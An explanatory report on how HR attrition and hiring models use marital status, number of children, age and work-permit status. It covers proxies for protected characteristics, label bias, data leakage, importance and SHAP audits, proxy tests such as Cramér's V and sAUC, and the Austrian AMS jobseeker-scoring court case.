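# Marital status, family size, age and work-permit status in HR prediction models: proxies, audits and legal limits

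## What HR prediction models do and when their inputs become a discrimination problem

Employers use statistical models to estimate how workers and job applicants will behave. An attrition model estimates how likely a current employee is to leave, and a hiring model scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Both use features, which are individual pieces of information about a person. Published attrition models have included age, sex, marital status, number of children and work-permit status. These features may help predict resignations, but in many places they are also characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment, or are closely tied to such characteristics.

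Two hypothetical analysts have the same job, pay and length of service, but one is 27 and single and the other is 41 and married. In a logistic regression, an early method for predicting who will leave, each feature adds to or subtracts from a total z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts into a probability. If the married analyst's total is −1, the predicted chance of leaving is 27%. If being single adds 0.6 and being 27 instead of 41 adds 0.4, the younger analyst's total is 0 and the predicted chance is 50%. The difference comes entirely from age and marital status, not from anything either analyst has done at work.

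The gap runs in the same direction in a dataset that many attrition studies use. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) lists age, gender and marital status among the dataset's columns, and *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis* (2020) found that the married staff in it were less likely to leave. However, IBM's data scientists made up all 1,470 records, according to *Job Attrition*, a documentation page for the tidymodels statistical software.

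The link between marital status and wanting to leave varies between workforces. *Exploring the Predictors of Nurses’ Turnover Intentions Through Neural Network Modeling*, a Lithuanian study, cites earlier work in which younger and unmarried nurses were more likely to want to leave, but cautions that working conditions may explain much of this. In Kenya's referral hospitals, by contrast, *Intentions to leave the job and nursing profession among nurses* found that the odds of intending to quit the profession were about three times higher for married nurses than for single ones. The weight a model gives to "single" therefore reflects the records it was trained on. An employer that adopts a weight derived from another workforce's data may be penalising people for a pattern that its own staff do not show.

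### From personnel records to a score

In *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017), Ribes, Touahri and Perthame describe how they built a turnover model at a real company, with the figures disguised for confidentiality. They began with two years of records on about 1,000 people in one job category. Company experts helped them pick the features: region, business unit, time in post, tenure, performance ratings, age, gender, team size and similar facts about each person's manager.

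The researchers then chose the label, the past outcome that the model has to predict, which was either "Terminated" or "Active". They removed everyone who had retired or been dismissed, so "Terminated" meant resigned. They then used a statistical filter to discard the least informative features, including age and gender, fitted several kinds of model on part of the data, and tested them on the rest.

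An HR prediction model gives each person a score, and a threshold determines whose names go on a list. Ribes and colleagues' model listed about 40% of staff, although only about 20% resigned in a year. They had given leavers extra weight in training, a common adjustment when the data contain few leavers, which probably explains much of the excess.

These systems routinely flag employees who go on to stay. Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models*, trained several models on 74,498 records with age, gender and marital status among the inputs. Their most accurate model found 74% of the leavers, but about a quarter of the people it flagged had stayed. Another model found 85% of the leavers, but a third of the people it flagged had stayed. Similarly, an employer who lowers the threshold on a single model can find more leavers but will wrongly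 flag more people who stay.

The label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, needs as much scrutiny as the features. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If workers with an immigrant background live further out and depend on unreliable transport, this definition disadvantages them even before anyone chooses the features. "Left within a year" has a similar problem. If a company passed over young mothers for promotion and they resigned, its records would show that they left but not why. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, explains more generally that a computer treats its training examples as correct,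 even if prejudice shaped them.

An employer can now skip these steps and ask a language model for a prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a test prompt with a description of a married woman aged 18 to 30 in a low-paid entry-level job and a yes-or-no question about whether she is likely to leave soon. The prompt contains no record of who left that company before, so the employer has no label to inspect.

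Hiring models follow the same sequence, except that an employer can observe how long people stayed only if it hired them. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) describes a Mexican platform that tries to work around this. During onboarding, large employers of warehouse, delivery and shop workers keep hiring as usual while new staff answer 42 personality questions through a WhatsApp chatbot. The label is whether the person is still there after 90 days. The platform trains a separate model for each firm and uses it to score later applicants.

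The models predicted well within each of the three firms in the study, ranking a worker who stayed above one who left at least 85% of the time. The same models did no better than chance when applied to another firm's workers, which is a reason not to buy a ready-made "stayer" profile. The 8,119 people in the training data had also all passed the firms' old selection process. Any groups that process kept out have few members in the data, so the scores for applicants from those groups rest on little evidence.

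### Who gains and who loses from a score

A high attrition score can benefit the employee. In UNLEASH's *Ask The Analyst* (2026), a column in which HR analysts answer readers' questions, one contributor lists counter-offers among the ways a company might spend money on employees whom a model flags. Ribes and colleagues simulated gentler measures, such as a change of manager or an incentive to stay through the first two years in a role. When a company uses scores this way, the single 27-year-old may benefit. The disadvantage falls on the married colleague, who does equally good work but gets no bonus because the company expects them to stay without one.

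The same score can also count against the person who has it. *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks* (Maurer, 2019) presents such models as a guide to whom a company should try to keep and where it should invest in development. An employer might well decide not to invest in someone who seems likely to leave. In Dave Zielinski's 2020 article for SHRM, the US professional body for human resources, the analyst Ben Eubanks worries that managers may deny a training course to an employee with a high score, although chances to grow are a main reason people stay. The prediction would then help cause the resignation. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst also quoted in the article, would give managers only team totals, because they cannot forget a name once they have seen it.

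Retention spending also depends on which employees the employer considers important. A contributor to the UNLEASH column argues that employers should put less effort into keeping staff whose departure would do the business no great harm than into keeping people in critical roles. So one of two employees with identical scores can get a pay rise while the other gets nothing. If men hold most of the "critical" roles, most of the retention budget will go to men, even when scores don't differ by sex.

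Occupational psychologists took up the discrimination question soon after such models spread. Speer, Dutta and colleagues (2019) wrote a practical guide to attrition modelling, *Here to stay or go?*, and Castille and Castille (2019) published a commentary on its legal side, *Disparate treatment and adverse impact in applied attrition modeling*. In a later paper, Speer writes that civil rights law may apply to scores once they inform employment decisions. A chart of resignations by department that nobody uses to make decisions about individuals carries much less risk than a ranked list of employees that a manager consults.

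The sharpest change of use comes when an employer turns an attrition model on applicants. Barvey, Kapila and Pathak (2018), in *Proactive Intervention to Downtrend Employee Attrition using Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, built a model on an extended version of the IBM data. It has 58 variables, with marital status and number of children under "individual" and the work permit under "legal". Besides flagging likely leavers, it predicts each employee's total length of service and subtracts the time already served:

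lead time = predicted total tenure − current tenure

If an employee is predicted to stay five years in total and has already served four and a half, the manager has six months to act. The researchers also propose using the model for recruitment. When several deserving candidates compete for one post, it would identify the one with the best "cultural" fit and the longest expected stay.

An applicant's current tenure is zero, so the lead time equals the predicted total tenure, and the formula ranks candidates by how long they are expected to stay. An applicant also has no performance rating at the company, no date of last promotion and no recent change of manager. The model has to rely on previous jobs, distance from the office, marital status, children and the work permit, so personal features influence the prediction more when the stakes are highest. As an employee, the single 27-year-old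 might have received a bonus because of a high score, but as an applicant they lose the job to the married candidate.

### Protected characteristics, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or age, on which a given law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a trait. An example is an employer rejecting a candidate because she is a woman, whether a manager or software applies the rule. Indirect discrimination means using a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even if no harm is intended. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that rejects application letters from a disproportionate number of people of one ethnicity.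 It also notes that the nearest US terms are disparate treatment for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts that the US Supreme Court developed the idea of indirect discrimination in an employment case and that European law then adopted it.

A proxy is a feature that carries enough information about a protected characteristic to stand in for it. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that sold turnover predictions to employers. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of quitting. Because American cities are segregated by race, distance can also be a good indicator of a worker's race, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept using it.

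An employer can use a proxy on purpose, for instance by sorting applicants by postcode to keep out an ethnic group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this masking and describes accidental use of proxies as probably more common. Barocas and Selbst agree, reasoning that discrimination at work is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from elaborate efforts to hide it.

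Unawareness means deleting the protected column and doing nothing else to prevent discrimination. The Mexican platform has its applicants' gender, age and education on file but uses none of them in its models. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call unawareness an ineffective route to fairness because of redundant encoding, meaning that several features carry the same protected information. If an employer deletes "sex" from an applicant's file, the first name still reveals it, and a degree from a women's college or a gap for maternity leave may too. Deleting the name as well still leaves the college and the gap. An employer that leaves out age and sex still has to test whether 42 personality answers hold similar traces of them.

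### Three situations to keep apart

With these terms, the features in an attrition or hiring model fall into three situations.

Sometimes a model's input is itself a protected trait. Where the law covers age, an employer whose model adds points for being 27 has to ask whether that law allows the use of age at all, and accurate predictions alone don't make it lawful.

Some features, such as commuting distance and work-permit status, are proxies for protected traits. Few citizens need a work permit, so needing one is evidence of nationality and often of ethnic origin. The argument over a proxy is about how closely it follows the protected trait and how much the employer needs it. Barocas and Selbst concede that neither question has an obvious cut-off. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that UK law can treat a criterion as direct discrimination when it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic,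 as pregnancy does to being female.

And sometimes a feature does harm only in combination with another. Children and sex are the case to watch. Imagine a company with 100 mothers, 100 fathers, 100 women without children and 100 men without children, whose model flags them as likely leavers at these rates:

| | With children | Without children | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
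| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A hypothetical model flags mothers three times as often as fathers, yet separate audits by sex and by parenthood find no gap. If flagged employees lose training, being a parent makes women more likely to lose it and men less likely. The mechanism is ordinary. Tree-based models, which dominate this field, are popular partly because they pick up such interactions without anyone having to specify them.

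Whether a feature is legally protected depends on the jurisdiction. Anti-discrimination law is only partly harmonised even within the European Union, as *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) points out, and the differences are wider outside it. Britain's Equality Act protects people who are married or in a civil partnership. The main US federal statute on employment discrimination does not list marital status, though some states protect it. A multinational that runs one attrition model everywhere may therefore be using a feature that is protected in one office but matters legally in another only if it is a proxy for a protected one or contributes to discrimination in combination with other features.

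## Finding the features in the data and the model

Before judging a model, an employer has to know whether it uses marital status, number of children, age or work-permit status. A column called "MaritalStatus" is easy to spot, but the same fact may also appear in a tax form or an insurance record, and data scientists often use it to build new columns whose names don't show what they are based on.

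### Tracing the features through company records

The employer has to trace the data in both directions. It follows each column in the finished model back through the preparation code to the form where someone first entered the information. This uncovers columns that hold one of the four facts under an odd name. The employer also lists every system that holds any of these facts and checks where the data go next, which shows what a later version of the model could pick up.

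| Feature | Where an employer may hold it | Columns it may turn into |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | HR master record, tax form, spouse's health cover | Married yes/no, tax class, type of insurance plan |
| Number of children | Tax form, children's health cover, parental-leave records | Dependants, people on the plan, days of leave |
| Age | Date of birth, pension file, graduation year on an application | Age, age band, years to retirement |
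| Work-permit status | Right-to-work check, sponsorship question on an application | Permit type, days until expiry, needs sponsorship |

The HR master record, the main file on each employee, is the obvious place to start, but payroll records often contain more about the family. In the United States, employees give their filing status on the W-4 form, which employers use to work out how much income tax to withhold from each pay cheque. The form also has a section for dependants. Health insurance records name the spouse and each child on the plan. An analyst who adds "number of people covered" to a model to measure how much staff value their benefits is also adding family size.

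Right-to-work checks produce the permit data. On the US I-9 form, every new hire states whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or another kind of authorised worker, and gives a date of birth. Many employers also store the permit's expiry date as a reminder to check it again. Applicants have no master record yet, so a hiring model depends on the application form and the CV. These provide permit status through the answer to a question about visa sponsorship, and approximate age through the graduation year.

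Engineered columns, which data scientists calculate from other columns, are the hardest to find by name. A column called "mobility segment", with values from 1 to 4, might divide staff by whether they are under 35 and whether they are married. Searching the column list for "age" or "marital" would miss it, and only the code that builds it shows what it contains.

### How a model uses marital status

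Many published models use IBM's attrition file. The AI Governance Lab's *Datasheet — RetainIQ Training Data (IBM HR Attrition)*, written for a course, explains that IBM made the file to demonstrate its Watson Analytics software and never documented how it generated the records. The file's 1,470 employees are invented, and it has no columns for children or work permits.

| Marital status | Employees | Leavers | Leaving rate |
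|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 470 | 120 | 25.5% |
| Married | 673 | 84 | 12.5% |
| Divorced | 327 | 33 | 10.1% |
| All | 1,470 | 237 | 16.1% |

Algan, Turan and Aktaş ran a chi-squared test on the file, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if marital status and leaving were unrelated. Their statistic was 46.16, and the counts in the table give the same figure. They attribute the high rate among single staff to the lower cost of moving without a family, and suggest retention programmes for single employees. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a notebook on the same file, suggests financial stability and lifestyle as possible reasons. However, the employees are fictional and IBM's data scientists designed the pattern, so it is not evidence about real single people.

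A logistic regression can only use numbers, so an analyst has to convert "Single", "Married" and "Divorced" first, usually by one-hot encoding, which creates a yes/no column for each value. Analysts normally leave one value out as the baseline, because anyone who is neither married nor divorced must be single. The columns then include "Married" and "Divorced" but not "Single", although the model still treats single people differently from everyone else.

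The regression in *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis* uses single staff as the baseline. Other things being equal, it multiplies the odds of leaving by an odds ratio of 0.427 for married staff and 0.304 for divorced staff. A single employee with a predicted 30% chance of leaving has odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. If that person were married, the odds would be 0.429 × 0.427 = 0.183, a chance of about 15%. If divorced, the chance would be about 12%.

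A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to each record, such as "under 31?" and then "single?", and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. One branch can therefore have the same effect as an engineered "young and single" column, even though nobody built one. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, while a boosted model adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

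Some analysts convert marital status for trees in a way that makes it harder to recognise. For their tree models, Alqahtani, Almagrabi and Alharbi (2025), in *Predicting Employee Attrition in the Saudi Private Sector Using Machine Learning*, replaced each marital status with a number based on how often people with that status had left. They used an m-estimate, which pulls small groups towards the overall rate:

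encoded value = (leavers in the group + m × overall leaving rate) / (people in the group + m)

With m = 10 and IBM's counts, "Single" becomes (120 + 1.6)/480 = 0.253 and "Married" becomes 0.125. If the file also had two widowed employees who had both left, "Widowed" would become about 0.30 instead of 1. The model now has a column of decimals instead of category names, but the column still encodes marital status, along with each group's past leaving rate.

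With this method, an analyst should calculate the values from the training records only, because otherwise each test record affects its own input. Alqahtani and colleagues describe the encoding before they describe splitting their data. If they also worked in that order, the 90% accuracy of their best model is somewhat too high.

Age needs no conversion to a number, but its format still matters. In a logistic regression that takes age in years, the step from 25 to 26 counts as much as the step from 55 to 56. Age bands allow a separate weight for each group. A tree's cut-offs are set during training, so an employer's model may split workers at age 34.5, a cut-off no manager chose, simply because that number best separated leavers from stayers in the training data.

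A permit expiry column can reveal who is a citizen, because citizens have no permit and their entries are blank. Many tree programs can send blanks down a separate branch, and analysts often add a column that marks which values are missing. Either way, the model can divide staff by nationality using what looks like an administrative deadline.

### What importance scores can reveal

Once the employer knows which columns go into the model, it can use permutation importance to measure how much the model relies on each one. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 employees correctly. An analyst randomly shuffles the marital-status values among the employees and runs the model again. If it now classifies 820 correctly, the importance of marital status is the drop in accuracy, 3 percentage points.

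The result would be the same 3 points whether the model penalised single people or married ones, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect. Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues (2025) make this objection to importance scores in *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants*, a study of a large Italian financial company. They warn that an HR department relying on these scores could adopt the opposite of the policy it needs.

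Overlapping columns can make a feature look harmless in an audit. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists age, total working years and monthly income among the columns in the IBM file that may overlap heavily with others. If an analyst shuffles age but leaves total working years alone, the model still has a rough measure of age, and its accuracy may hardly fall. Shuffling the related columns together better shows how much the model relies on them.

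Shuffling a column to measure its importance can also understate the effect of a feature that few employees have. If 20 of 1,000 employees hold work permits, shuffling that column changes the value for at most 40 people, the 20 who lose a permit and the 20 who gain one, so accuracy can't fall by more than 4 points. This is true even if the model adds 30 points to the score of every permit holder. For a rare feature, the average effect on the people who have it is far more informative than the effect on overall accuracy.

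Rankings also depend on the model and the measure. In *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis*, monthly income and age are among the most important features in a random forest. *Integrating machine learning and explainable AI for employee attrition prediction* (AL-Ali, Alwateer and colleagues, 2026) uses the IBM file and a second dataset, and identifies overtime, job level and job satisfaction as critical predictors. *Featuring Machine Learning Models to Evaluate Employee Attrition* (Haque, Paralkar and colleagues, 2025) uses HR data from the data-sharing site Kaggle and identifies overtime, marital status and stock options. Stock options can themselves partly reflect marital status.

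Nguwi (2022), in *Ensemble Classifier-Based Features Ranking on Employee Attrition*, trained three tree-based models on 8,596 records with columns much like IBM's. Age was among the top ten features in all three, and Nguwi names it as the most important. Nguwi used Gini importance, which adds up how well the splits on each feature separate leavers from stayers during training. This measure is known to favour features with many possible split points. Age has 43 different values in the IBM file and marital status has three, so this ranking method may overstate the importance of age and understate that of marital status.

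SHAP values supply the missing direction by dividing the difference between one person's prediction and the average among that person's features. Suppose a model predicts 16% for the average employee and 40% for one who is single and under 30. With only "single" as input, it would predict 25%, and with only the age, 28%. Adding "single" first raises the prediction by 9 points (from 16 to 25), and adding it second raises it by 12 (from 28 to 40). The SHAP value of "single" is the average of the two, 10.5 points. Age gets 13.5 points by the same method, and together they account for the 24-point difference.

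With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which one could add them. In symbols, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the features in S. Real models have too many sets to go through, so software estimates the sum. A common shortcut fills in the "unknown" features with values from other employees, which can produce people who couldn't exist, such as a 24-year-old with 20 years' service.

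None of this shows why people leave. The clearest example comes from the Italian company, which pays some employees a bonus if they stay for an agreed period. In the SHAP analysis, having such a bonus raised the predicted chance of resigning. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues explain that the company offers the bonuses to people it already expects to lose, and that many recipients leave after the bonus expires, when the database often still lists it. The SHAP result therefore doesn't show that the bonuses drive people out, and it isn't a good reason for a manager to abolish them.

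The researchers are less careful when they profile one man in his thirties with a high predicted chance of leaving. They recommend raising his salary and performance premium because higher values of both go with a lower prediction. That may be sensible, but the SHAP values can't establish it, just as they couldn't for the bonus. The same error is easy to make with marital status. Single employees in a real company may also be younger and newer to the job, and a model without good data on length of service will attribute part of the effect of those differences to being single.

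The lack of proof that a feature causes resignations matters less to someone deciding whether a model is acceptable than to a manager designing a retention policy. The person judging the model needs to know whether it treats people differently because of the feature. A simple check is to change "single" to "married" in one record and run the model again. If the score drops from 30% to 15%, the model uses marital status, whatever the real reasons for resigning. If the score does not change, the employer still has to test whether other columns carry the same information.

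### Age in two real workforces

The Italian data also show how steeply real resignation figures can fall with age. The sample had 5,767 employees, of whom 309 (5.4%) had resigned. The leaving rate was 4.7% for women and 5.7% for men, a small gap next to the one between the youngest and oldest staff:

| Age | 18–25 | 25–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving rate | 15.9% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

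Age is an obvious predictor for a model trained on these records. But the rate falls similarly with length of service, from 12.0% among people with up to three years at the company to 0.6% among those with more than 30. The two are hard to separate because young employees can't have long service. The published rates do not show whether a 50-year-old who joined last year is more like other 50-year-olds or more like other newcomers. An employer would need to compare people of different ages with the same length of service before concluding that age improves the predictions.

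The figures are also not annual rates. The records of people who stayed date from January 2012 to June 2019, while the resignations date from the start of 2019 onwards. The researchers acknowledge that this prevented them from studying changes over time. It may also have made prediction too easy. If pay scales rose over those years, for instance, a model could use salary to infer which period a record came from, and therefore whether the person had left.

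Their random forest looks suspiciously good. Given one leaver and one stayer, it scored the leaver higher 99.9% of the time, compared with about 85% for the logistic regressions. Some of that gap could come from real patterns that a regression misses. An employer that sees a similar result should still test the model on data from a later year before trusting it.

By contrast, age was not a statistically significant predictor in a logistic regression that Alqahtani and colleagues ran on Saudi data, and neither were salary or job satisfaction. Job opportunities, job title and deserved promotions were among the strongest predictors. The researchers had kept 1,191 responses to an online questionnaire from private-sector employees, 515 of whom had left a job. Twelve features passed all of their selection methods, including health issues but not age, marital status or gender.

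The researchers suggest that age matters less because the Saudi workforce is young and career prospects affect everyone's decisions alike. A more ordinary explanation is that the questionnaire also asked for years of experience, which rises with age. When a regression includes two correlated features, either can lose its significance. Years of experience passed every selection method, so some of the information in age probably remained.

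A survey also records people's circumstances when they answer it, rather than when they resigned. Someone who resigned while single and married before filling in the questionnaire would appear in the data as a married person who resigned. People who have already left may also remember their commitment to the old job as weaker than it was. The 43% of respondents who had left a job can't be compared with the Italian company's 5.4%, because the survey covered past departures from many employers. The Saudi study gives reason not to assume that age predicts resignations everywhere, but it is weak evidence that age doesn't matter in Saudi Arabia.

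### How a blank field can give away the answer

The Italian company also recorded how many children each employee had, but Manafi Varkiani and colleagues could not use the field because it was blank for most of the employees who had left. Company policy is to delete such personal details, including education, when someone leaves.

A model given that field would have learned that a blank means a resignation. This is leakage, where a feature contains information that exists only because the outcome has already happened. If 90% of the 309 leavers and 2% of the 5,458 stayers had blanks, the rule "blank means left" would classify almost 98% of the records correctly. But it would be useless for prediction, because the company deletes the number only after the person has gone. Among current staff, the rule would pick out people who had never filled in the form.

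Filling the blanks with zeros, a common quick repair, would be worse. Suppose also that 40% of leavers and 40% of stayers really had no children, so that family size had no connection with resigning. The repaired data would look like this:

| Recorded number of children | Leavers | Stayers | Leaving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 2,249 | 11.4% |
| One or more | 19 | 3,209 | 0.6% |

Childless employees now seem about 19 times as likely to leave. An importance chart would probably put number of children near the top, SHAP values would show that having none raises the predicted risk, and the model would give high scores to current employees without children. The whole pattern comes from the deletion policy. In a hiring model, it would keep some childless applicants from getting jobs.

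Benefits data can leak in the same way. If an insurer removes the whole family from a plan when an employee resigns, every leaver's record ends up showing zero dependants. Permit records may leak too if the employer closes the file when the employee leaves. An analyst can catch many of these cases by comparing the share of blanks and zeros among leavers and stayers. It is more reliable to save a copy of the records on a fixed date, such as 1 January, and use it to predict who leaves during the following year, because every value then dates from before the outcome.

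### Citizenship and care duties in Austria's jobseeker model

The evidence is thinnest for work-permit status. The model by Barvey and colleagues includes this feature but uses an extended version of IBM's invented data, so it can't show whether real permit holders resign more or less often. A permit tied to one employer may keep someone in a job they would otherwise leave, while an expired permit may end a job the worker wanted to keep. An employer that records both resignations and jobs ended by an expired permit as "left" mixes voluntary and involuntary departures in one label.

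Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that used citizenship, among other data, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Citizenship is close to work-permit status but not identical, since many foreign citizens need no permit. In guidance for answering clients' questions, the AMS lists the personal characteristics the model used, which include sex, age in three bands, citizenship (Austria, the rest of the EU, or elsewhere), a yes/no entry for care duties, education, previous type of occupation and health limitations. The model also used the jobseeker's work record over the previous four years.

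*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documented the model's variables, their categories and the estimating function. One version of the model estimated the probability that a person would have 90 days of employment within seven months. It started from a base group of young men with little schooling and added or subtracted a weight for each way a jobseeker differed from them. It had 371 terms because it included many combinations of characteristics, so being over 50 could count differently for a woman than for a man.

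A much shorter formula with invented weights shows the arithmetic. The base group starts at 0.4, and the model subtracts 0.3 for being a woman, 0.5 for being over 50, 0.2 for citizenship of a country outside the EU, 0.2 for care duties, and another 0.1 for being both a woman and over 50. Two jobseekers have the same schooling and work record. One, an Austrian man of 27 without care duties, has a total of 0.4, which the logistic formula turns into a 60% chance. The other, a Serbian woman of 52 who cares for a parent, has a total of 0.4 − 1.3 = −0.9, which gives her a 29% chance.

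The 31-point gap in this example comes entirely from personal characteristics. Because the label is whether people found work, the forecast also reflects any bias in employers' hiring. Unlike an employer, the AMS used the forecast to decide what help to offer. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the system sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work, and that these groups determined which support measures and funding they could get.

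The legal dispute was largely about who made that decision. A 2019 leaflet from the Austrian social affairs ministry, BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, describes the model as proposing a group. The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. As the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, recounts in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the authority found no adequate legal basis for the processing. It also objected that only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and that some decisions might rest on the score alone. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

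The lower Federal Administrative Court first sided with the AMS, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in December 2023 and required a new review. On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled that the system did not breach the GDPR, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*. The court found that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their chances, were trained for the task and could correct the value the system calculated.

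By the time the AMS won, it had already had to delete all the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead. The ruling also gives little protection to an employer that wants to use the same inputs. It settled a data protection dispute about a public agency that allocates support, whereas an employer choosing whom to hire by sex, age or citizenship is also subject to discrimination law.

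## Testing whether a feature stands in for a protected characteristic

An employer that finds marital status or permit status in its model still has to check what other characteristics can be inferred from it. A proxy test measures how well the model's features predict a protected characteristic. The employer needs to know that characteristic for at least a sample of people, so a company that has never recorded its employees' ethnic origin can't test for proxies of it directly.

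### What each feature can reveal

Marital status is related to age, since most 22-year-olds are single and most widowed people are old. It can also reveal sexual orientation. Until the end of 2019, only same-sex couples could form a civil partnership in England and Wales, so that entry in an older personnel record strongly suggests that the employee is gay or bisexual. Where same-sex couples can't marry, the "single" group includes same-sex partners who have lived together for 20 years. Marital status can also indicate religion if one religious community marries much younger than its neighbours or rarely divorces. It reveals little about sex on its own, but an employee whose surname changed in the month of the wedding is probably a woman.

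The number of children is a rough proxy for care duties, which Austria's jobseeker model recorded as a separate variable. An employee with two grown-up children has a higher count than a colleague with a newborn, who probably has more care duties. The count can also indicate sex, because after a separation children more often live with their mother and may join her health plan. If the count rises from zero to one just after a four-month absence, the employee has probably been pregnant.

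Age has the most proxies. Someone who finished a first degree in 2004 was probably born around 1982. Long work experience rules out youth, since nobody with 30 years of it is 35, but short experience reveals much less. Someone with two years could be a 24-year-old or a parent who started work at 45. *Interactive Data Profiling of Task 3* (2023), an automated summary of IBM's fictional attrition dataset, gives a correlation of 0.66 between age and total working years and 0.47 between age and monthly income. *Exploratory Data Analysis* found a correlation of 0.78 between total working years and job level. If an analyst deletes age from this dataset, several of the remaining features still partly indicate it.

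Holding a work permit shows that someone is a foreign citizen, but some foreign citizens don't need one, such as a French engineer in Berlin. Permit status is less closely linked to ethnic origin, and the link depends on who migrates to the country. For example, a Canadian and an Indian in the same London office may both need a visa.

### Measuring the link between two columns

The simplest test is a table that counts people by the feature and by the protected characteristic. Cramér's V summarises the table in a number from 0, for no association, to 1, for the strongest possible:

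V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. The expected count for a cell is the count it would have if the two variables were unrelated. To get χ², an analyst squares the difference between each cell's actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men work part time. The expected count is 50 in each of the four cells, so χ² = 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2.

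Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about one column disappears when the other is known:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values, and p is the share of people with a given value or combination. In the part-time example, the uncertainty about an employee's sex is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, and knowing whether the employee works part time removes 0.03 bits of it.

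Alsaleem and Hasan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Mutual Information for Feature Selection in Employee Attrition Prediction*, apply the formula to the IBM file to rank features by how much information they give about whether an employee leaves. They warn that a feature can rank highly and still be a proxy for gender, marital status or age. To test for a proxy, the analyst replaces leaving with the protected characteristic in the formula.

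Like permutation importance, both measures can make a rare feature look harmless. If 10 of 1,000 employees hold work permits and another 140 are foreign citizens who don't need one, V is only 0.24, even though every permit holder is a foreign citizen. An employer should therefore also calculate the share of people with the feature who belong to the protected group.

The choice of data matters as much as the choice of measure. In the profile of the IBM file, no column has an association above 0.08 with gender. The men and women in this invented workforce do similar jobs for similar pay, which is unusual in real companies. An employer that tries a proxy test for sex on this file will find almost nothing, but should not expect the same result from its own records.

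### Predicting the characteristic from all the features together

A model can combine dozens of columns, so a fair test has to combine them too. Ceccon and colleagues do this by training a second model whose only task is to predict the protected characteristic. An employer can follow the same procedure:

1. Take the features that the attrition or hiring model uses, without the protected characteristic itself.
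2. Train a second model on part of the records to predict the characteristic, for instance whether each person is a woman.
3. Score the people left out of the training.
4. Calculate how often a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half.
5. Repeat with other random splits, because one split may give a lucky result.

The share in step 4 is the AUC, which Ceccon and colleagues call sAUC when the model predicts a sensitive trait. A value of 0.5 means the features predict the trait no better than guessing, and 1 means they separate the groups completely.

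In Adult, a widely used file of US census records, a logistic regression reached 0.93 for gender and 0.99 for marital status. Adult normally includes a column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which probably explains much of these high values. An HR file with a column for spouse's health cover could have the same problem. In a German credit file, the value for age, split at 25, was 0.79. In Folktables, another set of US census data, the value for ethnicity was 0.68.

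To find out where the information comes from, the researchers removed the feature most strongly correlated with the protected characteristic, retrained the second model and repeated this until the model did no better than chance. If its performance drops sharply after one deletion, the employer's data contains one strong proxy, but if it declines slowly over 15 deletions, the data has redundant encoding, meaning that several features carry the same information.

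Features that are each weakly associated with a protected characteristic can still predict it well when combined. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men agree with each of 42 questionnaire statements, and answers to different statements are unrelated within each sex. Each statement has a V of 0.2, and guessing someone's sex from one answer is right 60% of the time. Counting all 42 answers and guessing "woman" when more than half are "agree" is right about 90% of the time. Real answers are correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, an employer that checks the 42 columns one at a time could pass them all and still have a model that can largely tell women from men.

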